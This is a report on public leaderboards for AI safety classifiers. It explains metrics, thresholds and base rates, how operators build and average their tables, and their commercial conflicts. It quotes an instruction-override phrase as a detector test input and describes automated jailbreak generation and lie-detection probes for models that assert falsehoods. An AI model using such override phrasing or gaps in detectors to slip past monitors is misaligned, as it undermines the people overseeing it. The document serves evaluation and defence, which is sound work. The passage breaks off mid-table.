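# Open leaderboards for AI safety classifiers: how they are made, what they omit and how far their rankings can be trusted

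## What does a leaderboard for safety classifiers measure?

A safety classifier is a model or service that labels text, or the activity of an AI system, as safe or unsafe. Developers place these classifiers around a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot or a coding agent, to catch harmful requests and harmful answers. Companies, academic groups and volunteers publish leaderboards, which are public tables that rank many safety classifiers (called detectors here) by their scores on the same test material. The score measures how closely a detector's labels agree with the labels already assigned to the test examples, and the table reports how often and in which direction the two differ.

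### The kinds of detector

Detectors look for different things, so readers can make sense of a leaderboard only if they know which kind it ranks. Mozilla.ai's catalogue *Guardrails* lists eleven entries under prompt injection and seventeen under content safety, with smaller groups for personal data, invented facts and other problems. Lie detectors have separate leaderboards.

Most of the content-safety entries are guard models, which are language models fine-tuned (trained further, on a narrower task) to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential version of the design, developed at Meta. The model's input is a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the required output format. It returns "safe" or "unsafe"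 and, after "unsafe", the codes of the categories that the text violates. The probability the model assigns to that first word serves as a score. Inan and colleagues treat prompts and responses as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it, so a guard model can do well on prompts and poorly on responses. The *GuardBench Leaderboard*, a public table for guard models, accordingly has separate test sets for the two.

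Later guard models give other kinds of output. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with three labels, "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe", and a variant that judges a response token by token (a token is a word or piece of a word) as the main model writes it. Mozilla.ai's page on *WildGuard* describes a guard model that judges in one pass whether the request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the response is harmful. Hosted moderation services often give a separate probability for each category of harm; Inan and colleagues used the highest of these as the overall score. Testers have to convert such outputs to a common form to put them in one table. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, made in partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA, the testers converted every native format to either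 "safe" or "unsafe".

A prompt-injection detector has a narrower job. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* defines a prompt injection as an input that uses untrusted text, such as a web page or a document, to make a model carry out unintended instructions, and a jailbreak as an instruction designed to override the model's built-in safety features. Meta's detector, like many of this kind, looks for both. It labels a text of up to 512 tokens as benign or malicious. In Meta's example, a greeting scores 0.001 and an order to ignore previous instructions scores 1.000. According to *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, Meta's documentation for the larger version, the detector flags only attempts to override instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful. A request for bomb-making instructions with no attempt to override instructions should therefore be labelled benign, and a table built on harmful requests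 would count that as a miss.

Lie detectors judge the AI system's own statements. Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), a public lie-detection contest, defined lying as stating something the assistant believes to be false, and took consistent answers given without pressure to lie as establishing what it believes. The research group EleutherAI, which competed, reports that each entry had to return a number and a yes-or-no decision for every transcript. The contest had a black-box track, in which a detector could read the conversation, put further questions to the suspect model and consult a smaller trusted model, and a white-box track, which added access to the suspect model's internals. A lie detector can also be a language model given a suitable question. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, asked models for a letter (A for "I lied",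 B for "I was truthful") or for a score from 1 to 100. They also note that lie detectors score assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

Many white-box lie detectors use activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's activations. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim) describes deception probes as linear classifiers that separate the activations of deceptive responses from those of honest ones. To build one, EleutherAI averaged the activations from cases where a model instructed to lie did lie, then subtracted the average from cases where it stayed honest under the same instruction. The difference gives a direction, and the further a new response's activations extend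 along it, the higher the response's lie score.

Activation probes can also detect jailbreaks. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found linear probes comparable to a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. In Wizwand's *Safety Classification on WildGuard (test)*, a public table of published results, a linear probe with 5,377 parameters scores 86.86, while the guard model Llama Guard 3, with about eight billion, scores 76.85. The parameter counts somewhat overstate the probe's size advantage, since it cannot work without the much larger model whose activations it reads.

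Testers also use the word "probe" for a single test prompt. To keep the two meanings apart, this report uses "activation probe" for the small classifier just described and "probe suite" for the fixed set of test prompts used to score the detectors in a table.

### From four counts to a score

In an invented example, a detector flags 115 of 128 unsafe prompts and 6 of 128 safe ones. Any overall score that a leaderboard reports for these yes-or-no decisions can be calculated from four counts: 115 unsafe prompts flagged, 13 unsafe prompts missed, 6 safe prompts flagged and 122 safe prompts passed.

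| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 115 (true positives) | 13 (misses) | 128 |
| Safe prompts | 6 (false positives) | 122 (true negatives) | 128 |
| Total | 121 | 135 | 256 |

The usual metrics divide these counts in different ways.

| Metric | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall, true positive rate) | share of unsafe prompts flagged | 115 / 128 | 0.898 |
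| False positive rate | share of safe prompts flagged | 6 / 128 | 0.047 |
| Precision | share of flags that are correct | 115 / 121 | 0.950 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 2 × 115 / (2 × 115 + 6 + 13) | 0.924 |
| Accuracy | share of all prompts labelled correctly | (115 + 122) / 256 | 0.926 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the shares correct among unsafe and among safe prompts | (0.898 + 0.953) / 2 | 0.926 |

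Some tables also give specificity, the share of safe prompts that pass. It equals one minus the false positive rate and is 0.953 here. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average would be, so a high detection rate makes up for less of a detector's poor precision. A different draw of 256 prompts would have given somewhat different figures.

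Accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal here because the two classes are the same size. They differ when the base rate, the share of unsafe examples, changes. Suppose the suite had ten times as many safe prompts, 1,280, and the detector flagged the same proportion of them. It would then raise 60 false alarms. Its detection rate, false positive rate and balanced accuracy would not change, but precision would fall to 115 / 175, or 0.66, and F1 to 0.76, while plain accuracy would rise to 0.95. Base rates vary this widely among real suites. Artificial Analysis gives the share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, as roughly 7%, whereas 200 of the 450 prompts in XSTest, a set written to provoke false alarms, are unsafe. A detector that behaves the same way on two suites may therefore have an F1 of 0.76 on one and 0.92 on the other.

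### Thresholds and AUROC

The four counts depend on whether the detector flags each prompt. Most detectors first give the prompt a score, then flag it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a detector gives four unsafe prompts the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and four safe prompts the scores 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

| Threshold | Unsafe prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
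| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Each row is an operating point, meaning the detection rate and false positive rate that a threshold produces. The usual threshold of 0.50 is a poor choice here, since 0.25 catches one more unsafe prompt without flagging any more safe ones.

AUROC summarizes the scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe example gets a higher score than a random safe one, with a tie counting as half. Pairing each of the four unsafe prompts with each of the four safe ones gives 16 pairs. The unsafe prompts at 0.95 and 0.80 outscore all four safe ones, and those at 0.60 and 0.30 outscore all but the safe prompt at 0.70. The unsafe prompt therefore scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.875. A perfect ordering gives 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average. AUROC stands for "area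 under the receiver operating characteristic curve" because the same number is the area under a plot of detection rate against false positive rate at every possible threshold.

Hopkins and colleagues chose AUROC over accuracy because it does not depend on a threshold, and a badly placed threshold can lower the accuracy of a detector that orders its examples well. If all eight scores are divided by ten, their order is unchanged and AUROC is still 0.875. But a threshold of 0.50 now flags nothing, and balanced accuracy drops to 0.5, the level of a coin toss. In EleutherAI's results from the lie-detection contest, one of the organisers' baseline detectors, an activation probe, had an AUROC of 0.854 but a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500 on one combination of dataset and model. A threshold above or below nearly all the scores would explain this.

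AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold because it gives weight to all of them, including those that flag a third of all harmless traffic, which few products could tolerate. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, a service with a million safe prompts a day would raise 10,000 false alarms. A high AUROC does little to guarantee good detection at such low rates. Meta reports an AUROC of 0.987 for the first version of Prompt Guard and 0.998 for the second, but at a false positive rate of 1% the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second 97.5%. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception in AI agents, an activation probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979 detected 56.8% of the positive cases at a false positive rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. *PromptShield* (2025), which offers a test set and a detector for prompt injection, compares detectors at low false positive rates for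 this reason. For a reader who means to deploy a detector, the detection rate at a stated low false positive rate is more informative than AUROC, but measuring it requires a large set of safe prompts, because 1% of the 128 in the invented suite is about one prompt.

A detector that returns only a label still has an operating point, even though the user has no threshold to adjust. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label, which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. For the largest version, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores on ToxicChat's prompts of 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. On another suite, Aegis, strict mode scores higher, at 91.4 against 76.0. Training can also shift the operating point. In the Qwen Team's early experiments, doubling the share of safe training examples made the model more permissive with borderline prompts.

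### Why tables list detectors that detect nothing

A detector that flags every prompt would catch all 128 unsafe prompts in the balanced suite and wrongly flag all 128 safe ones. Its precision would be 0.5, its detection rate 1, and its F1 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. A reader who takes F1 for a mark out of one would think this detector mediocre rather than worthless. Its score is this high because the F1 formula includes the unsafe prompts a detector catches but leaves out true negatives, the safe prompts it correctly lets through.

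A classifier that flags every prompt earns a higher F1 score as the share of unsafe prompts in the suite rises. Its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), where p is that share. Raucle, the developer of a prompt-injection detector, publishes a table called raucle-bench. The first version has 125 attacks and 40 benign prompts, so flagging everything would score 0.86. A detector that caught 90 of the 125 attacks with no false alarms would score 0.84 and rank below a detector that flagged everything.

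Raucle therefore lists two trivial baselines, always-block and always-allow, among the real entries to show what F1 a detector can get with no ability. Always-allow raises no false alarms and detects nothing. Raucle also prints the false positive rate beside F1. The comparison on the invented suite looks like this.

| Entry | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
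| Invented detector | 0.898 | 0.047 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Always-block | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Always-allow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both baselines score 0.50 on balanced accuracy whatever the base rate, and Raucle plans to add this metric. HiveTrace, which runs another public table, uses the harmonic mean of the share of safe content passed and the share of harmful content caught. This gives both baselines a score of 0 and the invented detector 0.92. By contrast, *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a comparison of 14 guard models, treats the detection rate as the critical metric because a miss is riskier than a false alarm. That may well be the right priority for some products, but a ranking by detection rate alone would put always-block first, because it catches all harmful content.

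### Who uses the tables

Product teams use leaderboards to choose a detector, and *CircleGuardBench*, a table from the moderation company White Circle, is meant for those putting a guard model into production. These teams have to consider more than rank. Artificial Analysis suggests that a social platform or a creative tool should watch the false positive rate, since blocked users get frustrated, and that a clinical tool or a child-safety service should put the detection rate first and accept more false alarms. In both cases, speed and cost can rule out the strongest model. Developers use the tables as evidence for their own products. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* presented the GuardBench ranking as public validation of the company's guard models. IBM's four best models scored 85% or 86%, while Nvidia's and Meta's scored between 76% and 82%. Researchers use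 leaderboards to decide which method to develop further, and in Aletheia's Quest the ranking also determined who got paid from the $50,000 prize pool.

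## How are the public tables produced?

To produce a leaderboard, an operator chooses test prompts, reduces their labels to safe and unsafe, connects each detector to the test, sets the thresholds, runs the detectors, averages the results and decides who may add an entry. Few operators document all of these choices, and several operators sell one of the detectors they rank.

### Choosing the prompts

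Most operators build on existing datasets. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) gives an unusually full account of how its datasets were chosen. The two researchers, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, considered more than 100 datasets on language model safety and kept 35. They wanted public English datasets with a permissive licence and text that could serve as a prompt or a conversation. They rejected social network posts, which differ from prompts in style, and datasets labelled by an automated tool, since a table built on such labels would reward detectors for agreeing with the tool. They also removed jailbreak wordings and kept only the plain harmful requests, so a good score on GuardBench is weak evidence that a detector can recognise a harmful request hidden in a jailbreak.

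Bassani and Sanchez then added five datasets of their own. Four are machine translations of the same 30,852 prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. For the fifth, they instructed an uncensored model to write safe and unsafe answers to harmful questions, which produced 22,180 question-answer pairs. The smallest of the 40 datasets has 40 prompts. Nineteen datasets contain only unsafe prompts, so a detector that flags everything would score perfectly on them. Bassani and Sanchez warn that such datasets can expose a detector's weaknesses but not establish its strengths.

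The tables overlap because their operators draw on the same public datasets. ToxicChat and XSTest are both in GuardBench and also supply 5,533 of the 7,232 prompts in the comparison by Artificial Analysis. White Circle's references for *CircleGuardBench* include HarmBench, AART and HarmfulQA, which are all in GuardBench too. When two tables agree on a winner, the agreement may be partly due to shared test data.

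Some operators write new prompts. Raucle assembled 165, including harmless ones that use phrases such as "developer mode" legitimately. White Circle generates jailbreaks automatically. A language model rewords a harmful request in many ways, other models discard the weak versions, and a target model receives the rest. If the target gives a harmful answer, the wording counts as a successful jailbreak. The resulting attacks have each worked at least once, though against a particular target model.

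### Reducing the labels to two

In the simplest case, the mapping is a few lines of configuration. Red Hat Developer's *Evaluating LLM guardrail configs locally with EvalHub* (2026) gives an example for a tool that lets teams test guardrails on their own machines. The user specifies the prompt column, the label column, the labels to block (here "jailbreak") and the labels to let through ("benign").

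Sorting the labels in other datasets into safe and unsafe takes judgement. BeaverTails marks each conversation against 14 categories of harm, and Bassani and Sanchez counted a conversation as unsafe if it belonged to any of them. They took the majority vote where several annotators had labelled the same text, and counted ties as safe. ProsocialDialog, one of the largest datasets in the collection with 25,029 conversations, has five grades, from "casual" to "needs intervention". Bassani and Sanchez counted the middle grade, "probably needs caution", as safe and the next one, "needs caution", as unsafe. Another operator could reasonably count the middle grade as unsafe too.

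A third label raises a similar difficulty. *C-SafeQA*, a dataset for testing models that judge safety, has the label "disputed". Its evaluation notes advise leaving out examples whose reference label is "disputed". If a detector can also answer "disputed", they advise reporting its results twice, counting that answer as safe once and unsafe once. The notes treat Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label the same way.

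Operators can also replace the old labels with new ones. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduces GuardZoo, a set of 32,460 examples from nine datasets. Its builders sorted the examples into 15 shared categories, had several language models check the labels, and left the final decision to people. White Circle used only models to label its responses. Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 each judged whether a response was harmful, and White Circle removed the responses on which they disagreed. This makes the remaining labels more consistent but also removes borderline cases, on which detectors probably differ most.

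### Adapters, prompts and thresholds

An adapter is the code that sends a test prompt to one detector and turns its output into a label. According to Bassani's documentation for the *GuardBench* software library, the user writes a single function that takes a batch of conversations and returns the probability that each is unsafe, and the library does the rest. An adapter for Raucle's table takes about 30 lines and returns one of three actions (allow, alert or block). Raucle counts both "alert" and "block" as a flag, so a detector that only logs a suspicious prompt gets the same credit as one that stops it. A separate column gives the share of prompts on which the detector chose exactly the expected action.

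An adapter's design can affect a detector's results. Mozilla.ai's page on *gli guard* documents an adapter for a detector with several outputs, including a safety label, toxicity labels and jailbreak labels. The adapter rejects a text if the safety label is "unsafe" or if the detector assigns any jailbreak label other than "benign". It records toxicity labels, but they do not change the verdict. It also leaves the overall score field empty, so a tester who uses only the standard output cannot adjust a threshold.

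For a guard model the adapter includes a written prompt, and someone has to write it. Artificial Analysis sorted its entries into four groups by how much text the testers supplied:

- Some detectors, among them Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, received each test prompt through their own built-in template or service.
- WildGuard and two NVIDIA models needed a template that the developer had published.
- Three families of detector, gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma, judge text against a policy that the user provides, so Artificial Analysis wrote a broad one for each.
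- OpenAI's gpt-oss models are general-purpose and have no safety template, so Artificial Analysis wrote the whole instruction and called the results exploratory.

In the last two groups, the score depends partly on the testers' own wording, which can make a large difference. When Bassani and Sanchez gave the general-purpose model Mistral 7B another guard model's policy, its F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.415 to 0.671.

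Operators have no common rule for thresholds either. Artificial Analysis used the verdict each detector returned. Raucle runs its own detector at three settings and lists each one separately. Guardrails AI judges jailbreak detectors in its *AI Guardrails Index* by "Max F1", which normally means the F1 score at the threshold that gives each detector its highest F1 on the test data. GuardionAI, a security company, used "medium to medium-high" sensitivity for its *Prompt Security Leaderboard*. The resulting false positive rates range from 0.3% for Amazon's product to 16.3% for GuardionAI's own, so the F1 scores compare detectors at very different operating points.

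### Running and averaging

Artificial Analysis sent all 7,232 prompts to every detector at temperature 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's output. It measured speed separately by sending 450 prompts one at a time, after 20 unrecorded warm-up requests. It hosted nearly all the models itself on the same class of hardware, but had to reach OpenAI's moderation service over the internet.

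Choosing how to average the scores involves more judgement. ToxicChat makes up 70% of Artificial Analysis' prompts and would dominate a pooled score, so the testers gave each of the three datasets equal weight. XSTest has only 450 prompts, so each one counts roughly eleven times as much as a ToxicChat prompt.

The public GuardBench leaderboard averages six F1 scores, one for English prompts, one for English responses, and one for each of the four translations. Five of the six therefore come from largely the same prompts in different languages, and responses account for a sixth of the average. The responses all come from single-turn conversations, so the leaderboard omits the six multi-turn datasets in the paper. IBM Research therefore overstated the coverage of its models' leaderboard scores when it described them as results across all 40 datasets.

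HiveTrace calculates the scores in its table, GuardRate, by averaging in three stages. It gives each dataset the harmonic-mean score described earlier, then takes the harmonic mean of the datasets within each group, such as jailbreaks, and finally takes the geometric mean of the groups. For two groups, the geometric mean is the square root of their product. If a detector scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30 on three jailbreak datasets, the ordinary average is 0.72, but the harmonic mean is only 0.55 because the lowest score has the most influence on it. If the detector scores 0.90 on a second group, its final score is 0.70. HiveTrace says that the geometric mean "penalizes imbalance more strongly". It does so compared with an ordinary average, but a harmonic mean at this last stage would have penalized imbalance even more, giving 0.68.

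White Circle's *CircleGuardBench* includes speed in its ranking. Its score combines the product of several F1 scores with a deduction for moderation errors and a penalty for time. A perfect detector that is as slow as the rules allow scores 0.70, so it would rank below a fast detector whose accuracy component is only 0.75. A product team that needs a fast detector may accept that trade-off, but readers cannot recover a detector's accuracy from the combined score.

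### Publishing and accepting new entries

Raucle keeps its prompts, code and results in a public repository. An automatic job reruns the benchmark every Monday and saves the results there. Anyone can propose a new adapter or prompt through a pull request, which is a request to merge a change into the shared code. The same script then scores every detector.

Bassani asks developers who want to be listed on the GuardBench leaderboard to get in touch, but does not say who then runs the test. In one version of the documentation, Bassani also promises scripts for reproducing all results, but has commented that sentence out in another.

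White Circle says that developers run the CircleGuardBench evaluation themselves and upload a results file, and that their model joins the table after validation. The table can therefore mix White Circle's own measurements with self-reported ones. Checking the uploaded file can catch missing items or faulty arithmetic, but White Circle would have to rerun the named detector to confirm that it produced the labels.

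*GuardArena Live*, a small table by a developer who publishes as fevziegeyurtsevenler, runs entirely in the visitor's browser. The visitor enters a blocklist of forbidden phrases or text patterns, and the browser scores it on 337 English and Turkish prompts. The tool doesn't run visitors' code, for security reasons, so nobody can enter a guard model. It is more a private test than a public leaderboard, because the ranking disappears when the visitor reloads the page.

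### The tables side by side

| Table | Operator | Test material | Ranking score | Route for new entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | Bassani and Sanchez, Joint Research Centre | 40 datasets of 40 to 30,852 examples in the paper; six combined sets on the leaderboard | mean of six F1 scores | contact the operator |
| raucle-bench | Raucle | 125 attacks, 40 benign prompts | F1, with false positive rate alongside | pull request with an adapter |
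| GuardRate | HiveTrace | groups of datasets, sizes unpublished | harmonic means, then a geometric mean | none described |
| *GuardArena Live* | individual developer | 337 prompts, English and Turkish | mean of miss rate and false positive rate | blocklist entered in the browser |
| *CircleGuardBench* | White Circle | 17 categories of harm, number of prompts not stated | F1 scores, errors and speed combined | upload of self-run results |
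| AI Guardrails Index, jailbreaking | Guardrails AI | 2,950 samples | Max F1 | none described |
| Guardrail comparison | Artificial Analysis, with NVIDIA | 7,232 prompts from three datasets | mean of three F1 scores | none described |

The samples in the AI Guardrails Index are spread very unevenly across attack types. Guardrails AI lists 13 types, of which role-play has 1,124 samples and "glitch tokens" has two. The unit in the table's latency column is probably wrong. The table gives 1.83 milliseconds for Claude 3 Haiku, which is far too fast for a large hosted model, and the index's summary chart shows latency in seconds.

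The invented suite uses 128 examples per class for illustration, and none of these tables has exactly that number. The closest is raucle-bench, with 125 attacks but fewer than a third as many benign prompts. Some of the datasets in GuardBench are similar in size and more balanced. I-Physical-Safety has 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, DICES 350 has about 175 conversations of each kind, and XSTest has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts.

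### Tables that copy scores from papers

Wizwand collects scores from research papers and ranks them by dataset, without running any detectors itself. Its page *SOTA Safety Classification benchmarks and papers with code* lists 46 such tables ("SOTA" stands for state of the art). Each score was originally self-reported by researchers who chose the prompts, the threshold and the competing detectors.

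Nobody reconciles the numbers in the collection, so its tables are inconsistent. XSTest has two tables, "XSTest" and "XSTest (test)", with different leaders. WildGuardMix appears under three spellings or subsets. Some F1 scores are on a scale from 0 to 1 and others on a scale from 0 to 100, so one leader has 0.94 and another has 94. In three tables the leader is an entry called "Oracle". Researchers usually give that name to an upper limit calculated with information that no real detector would have, so the top entry in those tables may not be a usable detector.

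Copying results also leaves out the conditions of the test. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) developed a prompt-injection detector and, for each comparison with a competitor, reset its threshold to match the competitor's published false positive rate. This is a careful way to compare two detectors, but Wizwand lists the paper's results in four rankings, at positions from second to twelfth, and shows a rank and a score but no threshold.

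A table can also repeat one paper's comparison. All 11 rows of Wizwand's *Safety Classification on ToxicChat jailbreaking* date from May 2026, which suggests a single source, and a new detector seldom ranks low in the paper that introduces it. Wizwand is useful as an index to the literature if the reader then reads the papers.

### Operators that rank their own products

Several of the operators that run every detector themselves also rank their own products. Guardrails AI ranks its Detect Jailbreak first on jailbreaks, just ahead of Claude 3 Haiku, and its PII detector first on personal data. White Circle, which says its business is enforcing guardrails for other firms, released CircleGuardBench together with two models of its own. It reported that they did better than ShieldGemma, Prompt Guard and OpenAI's tools on all key metrics.

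GuardionAI's *Prompt Security Leaderboard* ranks the company's own ModernGuard first, with an F1 of 86.3%. Microsoft's product is second, with 43.0%. Four of the eight rows, including Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and Lakera's Guard, have a rank but no scores.

Raucle and HiveTrace both have a commercial interest in how buyers compare detectors. Raucle calls its table "the referee of the field", but it also develops raucle-detect, the engine behind its security platform. Apart from two trivial baselines, the first version of the table has adapters only for raucle-detect, at three settings, and one outside detector, LLM Guard. Raucle is waiting for volunteers to write adapters for Llama Guard, Lakera Guard and three others. HiveTrace offers guardrails to businesses and publishes a family of detectors called GLiNER Guard.

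NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis' partner in its comparison, has an interest in the results because its own models are included. Among them are Nemotron 3 Content Safety, several variants of Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and two older guard models. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it publishes every prompt it wrote, so NVIDIA's competitors can check for unfair wording. It does not say what the partnership involved or whether NVIDIA influenced the choice of datasets.

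An operator with a product can gain an advantage without falsifying anything, because its engineers know the test prompts and its staff choose the metric, the threshold rule and the rivals' settings. However, vendors have the money and the motive to build tables that might otherwise not exist, and competitors can rerun the open ones. Raucle publishes the prompts and the code, so its conflict of interest is easier to check than GuardionAI's. By contrast, the Joint Research Centre has no guard model on the GuardBench leaderboard, and the developer of GuardArena Live has entered only a few simple baselines in the contest.

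### Which tables are current

A weekly job updates Raucle's scores, but new detectors appear only when someone writes an adapter for them. The plan for the next version is to expand the dataset to more than 500 prompts.

The GuardBench leaderboard went live in 2025, when IBM Research reported that its own models held six of the top ten places. The 15 rows seen there since did not include Llama Guard 4 or Qwen3Guard, both of which Artificial Analysis has tested. White Circle's *CircleGuardBench Leaderboard* is somewhat newer and lists 17 open models, including Llama Guard 4. Three of the 17 are versions of Llama Guard, and most of the others are general-purpose models. The latest changes recorded in its public code, *circle-guard-bench*, appear to date from mid-2025.

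The AI Guardrails Index ranks Claude 3 Haiku and the first version of Prompt Guard, which Meta has since replaced. Guardrails AI also publishes the jailbreaking analysis on its main website, with the same conclusion. GuardArena Live deliberately uses a fixed, dated snapshot of its prompts. HiveTrace's description of its method is undated.

Artificial Analysis has the most recent detectors of the group, including Nemotron 3.5 and Granite Guardian 4.1. But it calls the work "short of a full Artificial Analysis benchmark launch" and gives no schedule for repeating it. Wizwand was still adding results in May 2026, which is easier for it because it only copies them.

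## What does a row leave out, and can that change the order?

A typical leaderboard row gives a detector's name, one or two scores and a rank. It usually leaves out the threshold, the share of unsafe messages to expect, the balance between false alarms and misses, and the policy behind the labels. Any of these omissions can put the wrong detector first for a given use.

### One threshold or many

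Some operators choose the best threshold for each detector separately on every dataset, which is what "Max F1" in Guardrails AI's index normally means. A product team cannot do this, because live messages arrive without labels and from many sources at once.

In a hypothetical case, two datasets each contain 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts. Detector A scores unsafe prompts at about 0.3 and safe ones at about 0.1 in the first dataset, and at about 0.8 and 0.4 in the second. A threshold of 0.2 separates the first dataset perfectly and 0.6 separates the second, so A's Max F1 is 1.00 on both. If both datasets must share a threshold, A does best at 0.2, but it then flags every safe prompt in the second dataset, and its F1 over all 400 prompts falls to 0.80. Detector B catches 90% of unsafe prompts and flags 10% of safe ones in both datasets at the same threshold, for an F1 of 0.90. A therefore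 ranks above B only when the threshold is tuned for each dataset.

In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tested a prompt-injection detector of the same name on 16 public datasets with 12,111 examples, using the same threshold for every dataset. They split the data into five parts and scored each part with a version of the detector trained on the other four. From these scores they chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that kept false positives at or below 1%. Goehausen and Sousa are engineers at the company that sells the detector, and Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* presents their report as part of the product's launch.

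They also give results for the threshold with the highest F1 and no limit on false positives.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest F1 with false positives at or below 1% | 95.4% | 1.0% | 97.4% |
| Highest F1 without a limit | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.7% |

A ranking by F1 would place the second setting higher, although it raises four times as many false alarms, because most of the test examples are attacks. Flagging everything would earn an F1 of 84.44%, which means that about 73% of the examples are attacks, and false alarms on the remaining 27% have little effect on the score. F1 also gives little guidance on where to set the threshold. When Goehausen and Sousa chose a threshold separately for each of the five training runs, the thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.48% and 98.68%.

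Gate AI ranks lower on some datasets because it uses a single threshold for all of them. On BIPIA, a set of 125 indirect prompt injections, its F1 is 80.2%, seventh of 16, and the best competing score is 88.0%. With the threshold reset for that dataset alone, Gate AI reaches 91.9% and would come first. Goehausen and Sousa print such adjusted figures beside the main ones and acknowledge that choosing and scoring a threshold on the same examples slightly overstates the result. The column comparing Gate AI with the best competitor on each dataset has a more serious bias, because it includes an adjusted figure only where the adjustment raises Gate AI's score. Gate AI was also trained on other parts of all 16 datasets, and the competitors' scores come from publications rather than new runs. Using one threshold with a stated limit on false alarms is sound, but these problems weaken the evidence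 from Gate AI's first places on eight of the datasets.

Readers can rarely apply the rule to other detectors themselves. The false positive rate was the metric most often missing from the competitors' published results that Goehausen and Sousa collected. The rate also varies a great deal with the safe prompts in the test. Independent tests of Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, found a rate of 0.7% on one dataset and 29.5% on another. Lakera advertises 0.1% to 0.2%, which Goehausen and Sousa say comes from its own internal benchmark with settings tuned for each customer.

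### The base rate

Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsafe messages and flags 1% of safe ones. On a balanced test its precision is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or 98.9%. In a service where one message in 1,000 is unsafe, 100,000 messages include 100 unsafe ones. The detector catches 90 of these and also flags 999 of the 99,900 safe messages, so its precision is 90 / 1,089, or about 8%.

A detector that is more cautious about flagging might catch only 70% of unsafe messages but flag 0.1% of safe ones. Its ranking against a less cautious detector can reverse when the base rate, the share of messages that are unsafe, changes.

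| | 90% detection, 1% false positives | 70% detection, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| F1, balanced test | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Precision, one unsafe message in 1,000 | 8% | 41% |
| F1, one unsafe message in 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The better choice depends on what happens to a flagged message. If people review every flag, they read about 12 messages for each unsafe one they find with the first detector, and between two and three with the second. But the second detector misses 30 of the 100 unsafe messages, while the first misses only 10. If a flag blocks the message outright, the first detector blocks about 1,000 legitimate messages in every 100,000, and the second about 100.

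By the same calculation, Gate AI's precision at one attack in 1,000 messages would be about 9% with the limit on false positives and about 2% without it. A product team can do this calculation for its own traffic if a table gives both the detection rate and the false positive rate. It can't do so from F1 alone, because many pairs of rates produce the same F1.

### Can the detection rate alone rank 14 guard models?

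*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, a 2026 workshop paper by three researchers at Domyn, ranks 14 models by detection rate. The test set has 79,331 examples from four public datasets, and 43,393 of the examples are unsafe. The researchers call the results surprising. Qwen3Guard, with four billion parameters, came first, while Llama Guard 4 (12 billion) and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) came twelfth and thirteenth.

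The paper has no column for the false positive rate, so the table below adds one, calculated from the detection rate, the precision and the number of examples in each class. The balanced accuracy comes from the paper's "ROC-AUC" column, which matches balanced accuracy to within rounding, presumably because the researchers calculated it from yes-or-no labels. That column therefore doesn't show performance at other thresholds. GuardReasoner's false positive rate is calculated from its detection rate and balanced accuracy instead, because the researchers apparently excluded some of its outputs as errors, so the full class sizes don't apply.

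| Guard model, in order of detection rate | Detection rate | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy | Place by balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.0% | 46.0% | 0.689 | 7 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 77.3% | 31.2% | 0.730 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 33.2% | 0.703 | 4 |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 31.4% | 0.698 | 6 |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 25.1% | 0.718 | 2 |
| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 23.8% | 0.714 | 3 |
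| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 24.1% | 0.698 | 5 |
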